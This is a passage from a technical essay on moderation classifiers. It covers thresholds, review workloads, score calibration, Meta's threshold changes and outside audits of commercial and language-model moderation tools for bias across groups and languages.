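With c at 1 and r at 0.1, this is 10% for perfect reviewers, 16% for those who make the usual number of mistakes, and 27% for those who misread B's dialect. By this formula, the platform should leave B's 20% band alone rather than send it to reviewers who misread the dialect. But recall in B would then fall from 62% to 41%, so hiring reviewers who know the dialect would be much better.

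### How much review hate speech needs

The classifier in this example is better than the public classifiers. HateDay, the random sample of tweets from one day in 2022, gives a more realistic idea of the review work involved. Tonneau and colleagues took the best public classifier for each language or country and calculated how much hate moderators would catch by reviewing the highest-scoring tweets.

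| Share of all tweets reviewed | Share of hateful tweets caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 20–40% in most languages and countries |
| 10% | 70–90% in most, but 40% in Turkish |

To catch more than 80% of hateful tweets, moderators would have to review at least 10% of all tweets. At HateDay's average base rate of 0.7%, they would read about 17 non-hateful tweets for each hateful one they found.

Ten percent of a day's tweets was 19,300 in Kenya and 5.1 million in English. *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 15,000 people reviewed just over 2 million items a day for Meta in 2021. At that pace, the English tweets alone would take about 38,000 reviewers. Tweets are probably quicker to judge than videos, and platforms have private classifiers, user reports and account histories that Tonneau and colleagues lacked. The true workload could therefore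 be much smaller, but nobody outside the platforms can say by how much.

Limiting the number of reviews also protects some targets better than others. Among hateful tweets that scored too low to reach the top 1%, attacks on political groups were overrepresented in ten of the twelve samples and attacks based on gender in seven. Attacks based on religion were underrepresented in ten, and those based on race in eight. A small review team would therefore often protect women less than religious minorities, even if the platform did not intend this.

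### Choosing what to review when time is short

Platforms usually send borderline posts to reviewers because a review is most likely to change the decision on them. Which posts count as borderline depends on c. Without a review, the platform would remove the post or leave it up, whichever had the lower expected loss, so a perfect review avoids a loss equal to the smaller of 1 − p and c × p. If c is 1, a review avoids a loss of 0.4 on a post in the 60% band and 0.2 on one in the 20% band. If c is 4, it avoids 0.4 and 0.8, so the 20% band should come first. If the platform then runs out of reviewers, it can remove the 60% band automatically, which would wrongly remove 480 posts across A and B.

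Lykouris and Weng find two faults with fixed thresholds. First, posts with similar average risk can differ in how much harm they could do. Suppose a post has a 5% chance of being a credible threat, which would be ten times as bad as a wrongful removal. Leaving it up has an expected harm of 0.5 wrongful removals, all of which a review would prevent. Another post has a 50% chance of being a mild insult, which would be 0.4 times as bad as a wrongful removal. Reviewing it would prevent an expected harm of only 0.2, although it looks more borderline.

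The other fault of fixed thresholds is that they stay the same while the numbers of posts and reviewers on duty change through the day. A busy evening produces a long queue, and abusive posts stay up while they wait. On a quiet morning, reviewers run out of work while mistakes just outside the thresholds go uncorrected. Lykouris and Weng propose estimating the harm that a review would prevent over the rest of a post's life, and sending the post to reviewers only if this exceeds a cutoff that rises with the number of similar posts already waiting. In their simulations, this did substantially better than rules that didn't factor in queue length. However, they assume perfect reviewers and don't compare groups. If few reviewers read a language, its queue would fill up sooner, and a rule like this could leave more of its posts unreviewed.

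Platforms can also shorten review queues by taking out posts they are highly confident break no rule, as Meta was doing with language models in early 2025. This frees reviewers for harder cases, but it adds another threshold, and every error at that threshold is missed abuse. If the model performs poorly in a language, abusive posts in that language could leave the queue before a reviewer sees them.

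### Keeping thresholds accurate as posts change

When people start writing differently, a post at a threshold of 0.9 no longer has a 90% chance of being abusive. Abusers learn to avoid the words that the classifier detects, and other people can start using words that used to signal abuse in harmless jokes. A platform can retrain the classifier, but recalibrating its scores with reviewers' latest decisions is quicker.

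Avadhanula and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, describe how the company did this for its review queue. Meta had many risk models, including separate ones for different kinds of violation, and their scores were not comparable. The system divides each model's scores into bands and estimates a multiplier β for each band from posts that people have reviewed:

β = Σ (weight × score × severity) / Σ (weight × score²).

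Severity is zero for acceptable posts. A post's weight shrinks every hour, and the system eventually drops the post altogether. Suppose reviewers checked 100 posts with a score of 0.9 yesterday and found 90 abusive, then checked another 100 with the same score today and found 60. Suppose also that every abusive post has a severity of 1. With equal weights, the estimated risk is 75%. If yesterday's posts count half as much as today's, it is 70%, and β is 0.78. A platform that still removed these posts because of a 90% threshold would be relying on yesterday's evidence.

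Meta updated its estimates every five minutes. The system also gave extra priority to posts whose risk was uncertain, because a band that nobody reviews produces no new labels. After the 2021 European football final, Meta added a simple model that detected certain emojis together with signs of hostility in discussions of football. The system could use reviews to estimate how reliable this model was, and reduce its influence once the surge in racist comments ended.

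The order of the queue depended on severity and predicted views:

value of removing a post = (predicted future views + constant) × severity.

The constant keeps serious abuse with a small audience from being overlooked. Even so, the formula tends to favour large communities, because attacks in small ones usually get fewer views.

In an August 2021 test, the new system raised the total value of the posts it sent to reviewers by 13% over the previous system, with a 95% interval from 0.9% to 25.2%. Meta ran the test in many languages, but Avadhanula and colleagues give only the overall result. They describe calibrating by risk model and score band, not by community, so a score could become too high for one dialect and too low for another while the average stayed right. The system set priorities for human review. A threshold for automatic removal needs more caution because its mistakes take effect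 before anyone checks them.

### Meta's threshold changes in 2023 and 2025

A platform may also change a threshold because it has reassessed how harmful each kind of error is. After the Hamas attacks of October 7, 2023, Meta temporarily lowered the thresholds for automatically removing violent content, hate speech, incitement and bullying from Israel and Gaza. According to the Oversight Board, Meta did this to prioritize safety, but the change made wrongful removals more likely. For example, Meta wrongly removed a video that appeared to show the aftermath of a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza. It used a classifier's score to decide both the removal and the user's appeal, without human review at either stage.

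Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* reports that Meta also lowered its threshold for offensive content in the region from 80% to 40%, and then to 25% for Palestinians. If the scores were calibrated, this raised c from 0.25 to 1.5 and then to 3. A spokesperson said that more comments from Palestinians broke the rules. That is a weak reason on its own, because a higher base rate already puts more comments above the same threshold. To justify the lower threshold for Palestinians, Meta would have needed evidence that each missed comment did more harm, or that its classifier scored abusive comments by Palestinians too low.

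In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the company's filters removed too many acceptable posts and that it would require "much higher confidence" before taking anything down. He called this a tradeoff and said that Meta would "catch less bad stuff". Meta also began to rely more on user reports, which shifted work onto the people under attack, who often have to read the abuse before anyone removes it.

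According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), weekly wrongful removals in the United States fell by more than 75%, compared with a fall of half reported in the first quarter. Some of this drop may come from removing fewer posts. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that Meta removed 3.4 million posts for hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier. If precision stays the same, halving removals also halves wrongful removals.

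Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first worldwide precision figures, which were above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. Meta removed fewer than 0.1% of all posts by mistake.

The evidence on missed abuse is harder to interpret. Meta reported that violent and graphic content became more common on Facebook in the second quarter of 2025 because of its effort to reduce mistakes. Other categories mostly stayed level. In the third quarter, violent content rose again, as did bullying, but Meta attributed this largely to changes in how reviewers labelled the samples. By the end of the year, the prevalence of violent content had fallen from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16%, which Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes to adjustments in its detection technology.

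The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found a much bigger change in Facebook comments directed at 100 members of the US House of Representatives. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* gives the Center's counts for the six months before and after the new policy. Total comments also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, so the table includes each category's share of the total.

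| | Comments before | Comments after | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of violence | 1,800 | 7,600 | 0.08% | 0.14% |
| Targeted hate | 6,900 | 30,000 | 0.31% | 0.54% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 0.71% | 0.71% |

Threats and hate more than quadrupled in number, but as a share of comments they rose by about 70%, and bullying didn't rise at all. The counts matter to the politicians, who received all of the extra abuse. The shares are more useful as evidence about thresholds, but they are still weak evidence, because Meta also started recommending more political posts and loosened its rules on speech, and the language models that labelled the comments were only about 79% accurate. Meta replied that the prevalence of hate speech was stable throughout 2025.

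### Thresholds for language models

When a platform uses a language model as its classifier, it can get a score in two ways. It can ask the model to answer A for "flag" or B for "do not flag", then read the probabilities that the model assigns to the two letters:

score = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)).

Instead of using token probabilities, a platform can ask the model to state its confidence, for example from 1 to 10. This is the only option with some commercial models, which don't provide token probabilities. A ten-point scale is too coarse to distinguish 95% from 99%.

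*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared models' token probabilities with their stated confidence on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven public test sets. All six general-purpose models were overconfident. Their token probabilities were off by an average of 13 to 37 percentage points, depending on the model. Stated confidence had a smaller average error for every model, between 4 and 19 points, but token probabilities were better at identifying the decisions most likely to be wrong. Hu also cites Liu and others (2025), who found overconfidence in models built for moderation.

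A standard correction, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds by a number T that the team fits on labelled data:

log-odds of the corrected score = log(P(A) / P(B)) / T.

The best values of T ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama 3.1, and the correction cut the average error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. A raw score of 0.999 becomes 0.68 after correction for Llama and 0.93 for OLMo. To remove posts at a corrected score of 0.9, a platform using Llama would need a raw threshold within three billionths of 1, so a raw threshold of 0.9 or even 0.99 would be far too low.

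Temperature scaling doesn't change a score of 50%, so it can't correct a model that is biased towards one answer. At the default threshold of 50%, Llama flagged 85% of harmless items, including a post about how hard and freeing it was to come out to one's parents. OLMo had almost the lowest calibration error of the six models and flagged only 10% of harmless items, but it missed 54% of harmful ones, including a statement that disabled children should be kept out of public schools.

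Hu finds that OLMo's errors do less total harm than those of the other five models when no more than 5% of posts are harmful. At A's base rate of 2%, however, flagging nothing would do even less harm unless a miss were more than ten times as bad as a wrongful flag. A platform should therefore set its own threshold instead of accepting whichever answer the model scores highest.

It also has to correct for the high share of harmful items in the test data. If a model is calibrated on data where half the items are harmful, its odds should be multiplied by b / (1 − b), where b is the share of posts on the real platform that are harmful. This assumes that harmful and harmless posts on the platform each resemble those in the calibration data. With this correction, a score of 90% becomes 16% in A and 4% in B. Fitting T on a random sample of the platform's own posts avoids the problem but takes far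 more labelling.

Changing the prompt can also change the scores. Hu reworded the instructions for four models on three test sets, and in 11 of the 12 combinations the model kept its tendency to flag too much or too little. Swapping the letters for "flag" and "do not flag" reversed that tendency in four of the 12. A team that edits a prompt should treat the result as a new classifier and re-estimate its thresholds for each group. Hu did not compare groups or dialects, so these tests can't show whose posts a new prompt would affect.

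*FlexGuard* (2026) reports that existing moderation models performed substantially worse when the required strictness changed, even when researchers adjusted the threshold or described the new standard in the prompt. Its model scores each post from 0 to 100 for severity, so a children's game and an adult forum can use the same scores with different thresholds.

A moderation system can also use a model's confidence to decide which posts go to reviewers. When Hu set aside the half of the items that each model was least confident about, the error rate on the rest fell from 17% to 8% for Gemma, but only from 32% to 25% for OLMo. OLMo was often confident when it was wrong, so reviewers would not have seen many of its mistakes. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) train a second model to predict which posts the first one gets wrong, and send those posts to people.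 The second model uses signals such as the first model's token probabilities and stated confidence. It needs examples of the first model's mistakes in every language and dialect it will handle, or it may miss errors where the first model is least reliable.

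## What outside audits of moderation tools have found

Researchers can audit a company's moderation tool without seeing the model inside it. They send it posts whose labels they already know and calculate error rates from the scores it returns. David Hartmann and colleagues did this for *Lost in Moderation*, sending more than five million queries to five commercial tools: Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation tool and Perspective API.

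The auditors ran the tests between March and August 2024. Perspective API is about to close, so its results are now mainly useful as an example. OpenAI still offers its tool but changes the model from time to time. Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI told the auditors little about model versions. A team considering one of these tools should therefore check that it is still available and rerun the tests.

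### Error rates on four datasets

The first experiment compared each tool's decisions with the labels in four English datasets. Civil Comments is Borkan and colleagues' collection of online comments, and HateXplain contains shorter posts with explicit hate. ToxiGen and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) focus on implied hate, without slurs or threats. Much of ToxiGen was generated by software, while SBIC contains real posts.

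In the table, the first figure is the false positive rate and the second is the share of hateful posts the tool missed. A score above 0.5 counts as a flag.

| | ToxiGen | SBIC | Civil Comments | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7% / 52% | 13% / 25% | 8% / 8% | 44% / 20% |
| Google | 39% / 36% | 50% / 22% | 58% / 2% | 77% / 4% |
| Microsoft | 16% / 64% | 32% / 42% | 20% / 28% | 61% / 10% |
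| OpenAI | 6% / 54% | 9% / 53% | 17% / 26% | 41% / 9% |
| Perspective | 1% / 75% | 22% / 55% | 3% / 21% | 42% / 21% |

One of these figures is a correction. The audit gives OpenAI's miss rate on ToxiGen as 33.2%, alongside an accuracy of 70.3% and a false positive rate of 5.6%. Half the posts in the dataset are hateful, so

accuracy = 1 − (false positive rate + miss rate) / 2,

which makes the miss rate about 54%. OpenAI's F1 score fits 54% too, and the other four tools' figures for ToxiGen are consistent with the formula. The audit also describes HateXplain as balanced, but all five tools' results imply that about 59% of the posts were hateful.

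Every tool except Google's missed at least half of the hateful posts in ToxiGen, and every tool wrongly flagged at least 41% of the harmless posts in HateXplain. Perspective's false positive rate ranged from 1% to 42%, so a tool's error rate means little unless we know which posts it was tested on.

Perspective's AUROC was 97% on Civil Comments and between 70% and 83% on the other three datasets. The Civil Comments result matches the 97% to 99% that Perspective's maker, Jigsaw, reports from its own tests, but Jigsaw also published that dataset. Buyers therefore have reason to be wary of a test set that comes from the company selling the tool.

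The overall tests on ToxiGen and Civil Comments also used only posts that all annotators labeled the same way. This makes the labels more reliable but leaves out ambiguous posts, where a tool would probably do worse.

### A threshold problem and a ranking problem

Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful posts in ToxiGen, even though its AUROC on that dataset was 82.9%, the second highest of the five tools. It usually scored hateful posts higher than harmless ones, but most of the hateful posts still scored below 0.5.

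Hartmann and colleagues point out that AUROC tended to be higher than accuracy, and suggest that badly placed thresholds may be part of the reason. This comparison needs some care, because AUROC is normally higher than accuracy even at the best threshold. If the scores of harmless and hateful posts follow two bell curves of equal width, with averages d standard deviations apart, then on a balanced test

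AUROC = Φ(d / √2) and best accuracy = Φ(d / 2),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a point. An AUROC of 82.9% corresponds to a best accuracy of about 75%. Perspective's accuracy was 61.6%, so its threshold cost it roughly 13 points. Amazon's AUROC of 79.2% corresponds to 72%, and its accuracy was 70.4%, so a different threshold would hardly have helped.

The best threshold on a balanced test may be a bad one for a platform. Suppose the ToxiGen error rates held in community A, where 2% of posts are abusive. About 29% of the posts Perspective flagged would be abusive, compared with 14% for OpenAI's tool. OpenAI's tool was more accurate in the audit, but switching to it from Perspective would reduce the total harm from errors in A only if a miss were more than ten times as bad as a wrongful removal.

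Google's tool had a more serious fault. The ToxiGen sample had 400 posts about Jewish people, half of them harmless, and the tool flagged 385 of the 400. It must therefore have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless posts. Raising the threshold would reduce that number, but it wouldn't make the tool useful. Its pinned AUC for these posts was 49%, about what random scores would produce. (Pinned AUC can mislead when groups have different shares of abuse, but here the shares were equal.)

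### Which groups fared worst

The audit compared results for posts about eight groups: Asian, Black, disabled, female, Jewish, Latinx, LGBTQIA+ and Muslim people. According to its text, the tools were most accurate on posts about women, followed by posts about Black people, and less accurate on posts about LGBTQIA+, disabled and Jewish people.

On Civil Comments, pinned AUC for Black people was the lowest or second lowest of the eight groups for four of the five tools. On ToxiGen, OpenAI's tool did worst on posts about women (82%) and best on posts about disabled people (93%).

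The results for LGBTQIA+ people depend even more on the dataset.

| Pinned AUC for posts about LGBTQIA+ people | Civil Comments | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 85%, lowest of eight groups | 90%, highest of six |
| OpenAI | 72%, lowest of eight | 95%, highest of six |
| Perspective | 86%, lowest of eight | 89%, just below the highest |

One likely reason is that the hate speech in HateXplain is more explicit, and explicit slurs are easy to detect. Whatever the cause, a ranking of groups from one dataset is weak evidence about which group a tool will serve worst on a particular platform.

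### Swapping the identity term

Comparing error rates has two weaknesses that Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge. The labels may be wrong, and one group's posts may simply be harder to judge. Their second experiment avoids both by changing only the identity term in a sentence. An auditor might send a tool "my neighbour is straight" and "my neighbour is gay", then calculate

difference = score with the dominant group's term − score with the marginalized group's term.

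A negative result means that the tool treats the marginalized group's term as a sign of hate. The team used 34 pairs of terms to make 25,738 pairs of sentences from Dixon and colleagues' templates and another 9,190 from HateXplain.

Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the score in every tool and both sets of sentences. The average increase was 0.24 for "gay" and 0.05 for the broader label. An increase of 0.24 would take a harmless sentence from 0.4 to 0.64, and a tool with a threshold of 0.5 would then remove it. A sentence that started at 0.1 would still be below the threshold.

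Amazon's tool had the strongest bias overall, against terms for Muslims and Jews, but this bias disappeared in hateful sentences. Scores can't go above 1, so an identity term has less room to raise the score of a sentence that is already hateful. OpenAI's tool was the least biased. Latinx terms often scored lower than "white". This may benefit Latinx people, but it could also mean that the tools were trained on too few examples of hate against them.

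Google's tool didn't strongly penalize the terms for Muslims in this test, although the team had expected it to, based on its error rates. The team suggests that the tool may have reacted to related words, such as "Islam", that the swap left unchanged. The method can only find bias tied to the words the auditor chooses to change. It also couldn't reliably test for bias against disabled people, because the templates didn't mention them and few HateXplain sentences did.

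### Tracing errors to words

The third experiment used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word contributes to a score by hiding different combinations of words and recording how the score changes. Suppose a tool scores a two-word post as follows.

| Visible words | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 |
| "gay" | 0.6 |
| "teacher" | 0.1 |
| "gay teacher" | 0.7 |

Adding "gay" raises the score by 0.5 when "teacher" is hidden and by 0.6 when it is visible, so its contribution is the average, 0.55. "Teacher" adds 0 or 0.1, an average of 0.05. The two contributions add up to the full rise from 0.1 to 0.7. Longer posts have far more combinations of hidden and visible words, so the team analysed only the tools' mistakes on ToxiGen and HateXplain. Even that took over a million queries.

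Words such as "gay", "Muslim" and "Jews" contributed heavily to wrongful flags. For Google's tool, 26 of the 50 words or word groups that contributed most were identity terms. But "Christians" and "Caucasian" also appeared in some of the lists of top contributors, so the tools may react to almost any mention of a group. When the tools missed hate speech, words with pleasant associations, including "lucky", "brave" and "health", had lowered the score.

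Two of the researchers then read 928 wrongful flags and 1,086 misses and sorted them by apparent cause.

| Share of each tool's errors | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful flags: neutral mention of a group | 20% | 18% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Wrongful flags: counter-speech | 9% | 9% | 7% | 6% | 9% |
| Wrongful flags: reclaimed language | 6% | 0% | 4% | 10% | 0% |
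| Wrongful flags: dialect | 7% | 1% | 6% | 7% | 5% |
| Misses: implied hate | 23% | 24% | 28% | 19% | 24% |
| Misses: unfamiliar or altered name for the target | 15% | 8% | 9% | 12% | 8% |

These percentages are shares of mistakes, so they don't measure how often a tool gets each kind of post wrong. Google's tool may have no errors on reclaimed language because it flagged so many ordinary descriptions of groups, which made up 35% of its wrongful flags. The figures for dialect also depend on how much dialect the datasets contain.

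The coders often disagreed with the datasets' labels. They judged 13% of Perspective's supposed wrongful flags to be hateful, and between 7% and 12% of each tool's supposed misses to be harmless. They were unsure about many others. Some of the error rates in the audit are therefore partly due to errors in the labels.

### Functional tests

A functional test checks whether a classifier can handle one kind of sentence. HateCheck, for example, has separate tests for counter-speech, negation and reclaimed slurs. *Lost in Moderation* reports that when HateCheck's creators tested Perspective, it had fewer weaknesses than the research models they compared it with but still struggled with all three.

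*HATEMOJI* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to emoji. Its test suite, HatemojiCheck, has 3,930 short statements covering seven uses of emoji. In one, an emoji replaces a threatening verb. In another, adding an emoji to the end of a neutral sentence, such as "My new manager is a woman", makes it hateful.

The suite starts with 2,126 hateful statements and adds 1,804 small variations on them. A variation might replace the targeted group with spiders or pizza, change "hate" to "love", or remove the emoji. Comparing a classifier's results on the originals and the variations reveals whether it relies on a shortcut, such as flagging every monkey emoji.

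Three annotators checked every statement, and the team replaced 119 that were ambiguous or unrealistic. The team found that existing classifiers did poorly on emoji. It then asked annotators to write examples that would fool a classifier, retrained the classifier on them and repeated the process twice. Training on the resulting 5,912 examples substantially improved detection of hateful emoji without making the classifier worse on ordinary text.

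The suite can't show how many mistakes a classifier would make on a platform, because the number of statements in each test was a design choice. It includes 440 hateful statements with a cheerful emoji attached and 120 in which an emoji stands for the targeted group. A classifier that missed all of the first kind and nothing else would find 79% of the original hateful statements, while one that missed only the second kind would find 94%. If people online used the second kind more often than the first, the classifier that scored 94% would miss more hate.

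Kirk and colleagues describe the tests as a minimum standard, and the tests work well for that purpose. A team knows what to fix when a classifier fails on simple sentences, but a classifier that passes may still fail on real posts, as the public classifiers did on HateDay.

### Where the audits agree and conflict

Moderation tools handle counter-speech poorly in nearly every audit that includes it. *Lost in Moderation* cites a study by Mihaljević and Steffen in which Perspective recognized antisemitism only at a basic level, missed implied forms and often mistook replies to antisemitism for hate. Dias Oliva and others found that Perspective over-flagged counter-speech and LGBTQIA+ communities. These findings agree with the later results from the five tools, although some of the datasets and methods overlap.

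HateCheck found no systematic bias by Perspective against particular groups, but the swapping experiment found higher scores for LGBTQIA+ terms in every tool. Both findings can be true. If changing a word raises a harmless sentence's score from 0.2 to 0.4, the swapping experiment records a bias, but HateCheck records two correct decisions at a threshold of 0.5.

The audit results differ most for Google and OpenAI. Achara and Chhabra compared flagging rates and ranked Google's tool as the fairest and OpenAI's as the least fair, while Hartmann and colleagues found almost the reverse. Google's tool wrongly flagged 58% of the harmless posts in Civil Comments, so error rates are more useful than flagging rates to someone who wants to post about their own community.

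### The 77% figure for Arabic

The best-known figure on wrongful removals in Arabic comes from documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee. York and McSherry (2026) repeat it in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, written for the digital rights group EFF, saying that Meta's algorithms for finding terrorist content "incorrectly deleted nonviolent Arabic-language content 77 percent of the time".

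Read literally, this is a false positive rate, meaning that the system deleted 77% of nonviolent posts. Other accounts describe the figure differently. WIRED's *Facebook Is Everywhere; Its Moderation Is Nowhere Close*, which drew on a redacted copy of the December 2020 document, reported that the algorithms "wrongly flag posts 77 percent of the time". MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021) attributed the mistakes to human moderators. Lien and Vishwanath's *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* describes 77% of content as misclassified, which would include false negatives. None of these accounts gives the denominator.

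Suppose people write a million Arabic posts a day, 1,000 of which promote terrorism, and the system removes 1,000 posts.

| What 77% could mean | Wrongful removals per day | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 77% of removals are mistakes | 770 | 0.08% |
| 77% of acceptable posts are removed | 769,230 | 77% |

The second row also contradicts the assumption that the system removes only 1,000 posts, and no other plausible number of removals would fit that row. Arabic was the third most common language on Facebook in 2020, and if the company had been deleting three-quarters of harmless Arabic posts, hardly anyone could have used the service in Arabic. The denominator is therefore almost certainly the posts that the system removed or flagged, so the 77% figure is about precision. It is still unclear whether those posts were removed or only flagged, which matters because a human may have reviewed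 a flagged post before anyone removed it.

Flipping a coin for each post in this example would give a precision of 0.1%, far below the 23% that the leaked figure implies, so WIRED was wrong to call the result worse than a coin flip. The system was still harsh on authors, wrongly flagging more than three posts for every one it flagged correctly. If higher scores meant higher risk, the implied c was above 3.3. Someone might defend that ratio for terrorist content, but there is no sign that anyone chose it.

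A Facebook spokesperson told WIRED that the figure was wrong and that the company had seen no evidence of such poor performance. Facebook didn't publish the per-language results that would have settled the dispute.

Reviewing the deleted posts themselves gives better evidence. The University of Edinburgh's *Deleted posts on Middle East conflict broke no rules* describes a study of 448 Arabic posts about the 2021 Israel-Palestine conflict that Facebook had removed. The researchers judged that more than half should have stayed up. This is clearly a proportion of removed posts, though only of those about one conflict. Arab News' *Facebook’s language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021) reports another internal finding, that Facebook had made a mistake in nearly half of the Arabic removals that users appealed. People are more likely to appeal when they think they did nothing wrong,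 so this figure probably overstates the share of mistakes among all removals.

According to The Intercept (2022), a review that the consultancy BSR carried out for Meta found that Meta deleted Arabic content about the 2021 violence at a far greater rate than Hebrew content. A gap in removal rates doesn't show how many of the removals were wrong.

Meta removed some Arabic posts by correctly applying a flawed rule. It treated the word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", as praise whenever someone used it about a person on its list of dangerous individuals. According to the Oversight Board, Meta acknowledged that this might remove a lot of speech that wasn't meant as praise, particularly by Arabic speakers. An auditor who labelled posts by Meta's own rule would count those removals as correct.

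Human reviewers can also make mistakes when they don't read the language of a post. Lien and Vishwanath found a Mandarin post in the leaked documents that meant roughly "go die" and that Facebook's software had translated as "Monkey". They showed four such posts to Mandarin speakers in Taiwan and the translations to English speakers in the United States, and the two groups differed significantly over which ones broke the rules. Some of the difference may be cultural, since the groups lived in different countries. The team also excluded 99 of the 274 English speakers for objecting to two or more innocuous posts, such as a birthday greeting.

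### Language models as moderators

Newer moderation systems often use general language models, and an audit of one model may not apply to another. In Hu's tests, the false positive rates of Llama 3.1 and OLMo differed by 75 percentage points. Among the five commercial tools, the widest gap on a single dataset was 55 points, between Google and Perspective on Civil Comments.

The audits also measure different things. GPT-4 had a low false positive rate in Gligorić and colleagues' test of counter-speech, while GPT-5.1 had low precision on Tonneau and colleagues' random sample of tweets. These results don't conflict, because hate was rare in the tweets, and even a low false positive rate can produce low precision when hate is rare. Tonneau and colleagues compared languages and Hu compared models, but neither compared dialects. Chance and Chang came closer by testing ShieldGemma on reclaimed slurs.

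Meta's claim that its new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans is even harder to interpret, because it is unclear from the statement Dupré quotes whether "mistakes" means only wrongful removals or also includes misses.

The average could also hide a serious decline in accuracy in a less-used language. Suppose human reviewers make 10 mistakes per 100 decisions in every language, and the new system makes 8.7 overall. If one language accounts for 5% of decisions, the system could make 20 mistakes per 100 in that language and 8.1 per 100 elsewhere. Meta's average and its employees' complaints about languages other than English could therefore both be accurate, and measuring how much worse those languages fare would require error rates for each one.

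## Tracking errors by group after launch

A platform can measure errors that outside auditors can only estimate roughly, because it has both the posts it removed and the posts it left up. It has to keep measuring them, because error rates from before launch soon go out of date as people change how they write, engineers retrain the classifier and experienced reviewers leave.

### Precision from a sample of removals

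To estimate precision, the platform draws a random sample of its removals and asks reviewers to judge each post again. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes the company's process, in which two people may judge the same post and a third decides if they disagree. Meta samples posts in several languages, but its enforcement reports give only one worldwide precision figure for Facebook and one for Instagram.

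A single random sample contains too few posts from small groups. If 1% of removals are in Amharic, a sample of 2,000 removals includes about 20 Amharic posts. With precision around 91%, the margin of error for Amharic is more than ten percentage points. Drawing 800 removals from each language reduces it to about two points. The platform can still calculate overall precision by weighting each language's precision by its share of removals.

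The same sample gives an approximate false positive rate, because almost all posts are acceptable:

false positive rate ≈ removals × (1 − precision) / all posts.

In community A, that is 2,580 × 0.38 / 100,000, or 0.98%, close to the true rate of 1%. A platform can therefore compare the risk to authors in different groups without labelling any of the posts it left up.

Reviewers who know that the system removed every post in a batch may defer to it, so the platform should mix in some posts that the system left up. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, points out that a confidence interval covers only sampling error, so if the classifier and the reviewers misread a dialect in the same way, a bigger sample won't correct the error.

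Quarterly averages can hide short failures. Meta reported that a bug more than doubled false positives for a very brief period in late 2025. If wrongful removals doubled for three days, the quarter's total would rise by only about 3%. Such a spike would be visible in daily figures, but frequent checks also produce false alarms. A platform that tests 20 groups every week at the 5% significance level should expect about one false alarm a week.

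### Recall from the posts left up

To estimate recall, the platform has to find the abuse it missed, which is rare among the posts it left up. As with a test set, it can label a larger share of the high-scoring posts and weight the results:

estimated missed abuse = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ.

Here yᵢ is 1 if annotators judge post i abusive and 0 if they don't, and πᵢ is the post's chance of entering the sample. An abusive post with a 1 in 50 chance counts as 50 posts. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

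Suppose a platform correctly removes 2,800 abusive posts in one language in a week and leaves up 700,000 posts.

| Score | Posts left up | Chance of sampling | Posts labelled | Found abusive | Estimated missed abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 up to the threshold | 5,000 | 1 in 5 | 1,000 | 80 | 400 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 45,000 | 1 in 50 | 900 | 4 | 200 |
| Below 0.1 | 650,000 | 1 in 650 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

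The estimated recall is 2,800 / (2,800 + 600), or 82%. If that estimate is right, a purely random sample of 2,900 posts would have contained only two or three abusive ones.

Most of the uncertainty in the recall estimate comes from the lowest band, where a sample of 1,000 posts contained no abusive ones. Each sampled post there represents 650, so a single abusive post would have cut the estimate to 69%. The sample is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, which would mean 1,950 more missed posts and a recall of 52%.

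If the scores are calibrated, the estimate is most precise when a post's chance of being sampled is proportional to the square root of its probability of being abusive. A post with a 9% probability should then be three times as likely to be sampled as one with a 1% probability. But a classifier may give very low scores to coded insults, or to most abuse in a dialect it handles poorly. The platform therefore needs to sample low-scoring posts at a reasonable minimum rate in every language. As in HateDay, annotators should also record whom each abusive post attacks.

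Using AI to label the sample would make this tracking cheaper. Meta announced in March 2026 that it was using AI to help measure how common violating content is. If the measuring model misses the same kinds of abuse as the model that enforces the rules, the estimate will leave that abuse out. People who know the language should check some of the measuring model's labels, including those on posts it labeled acceptable.

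### The implied threshold in each group

A platform can check whether it demands the same strength of evidence in every group by estimating each group's implied threshold. The line that Bakalar and colleagues fit to labelled posts scoring within a distance d of the threshold t is the one that minimizes

Σ wᵢ × [labelᵢ − β₀ − β₁ × (scoreᵢ − t)]², where wᵢ = [1 − (|scoreᵢ − t| / d)³]³.

A post at the threshold has a weight of 1, one halfway to the edge of the window has 0.67, and one at the edge has 0. The height of the line at the threshold, β₀, is the estimated probability of abuse there. Annotators have to label posts on both sides of the threshold, so a sample of removed posts isn't enough.

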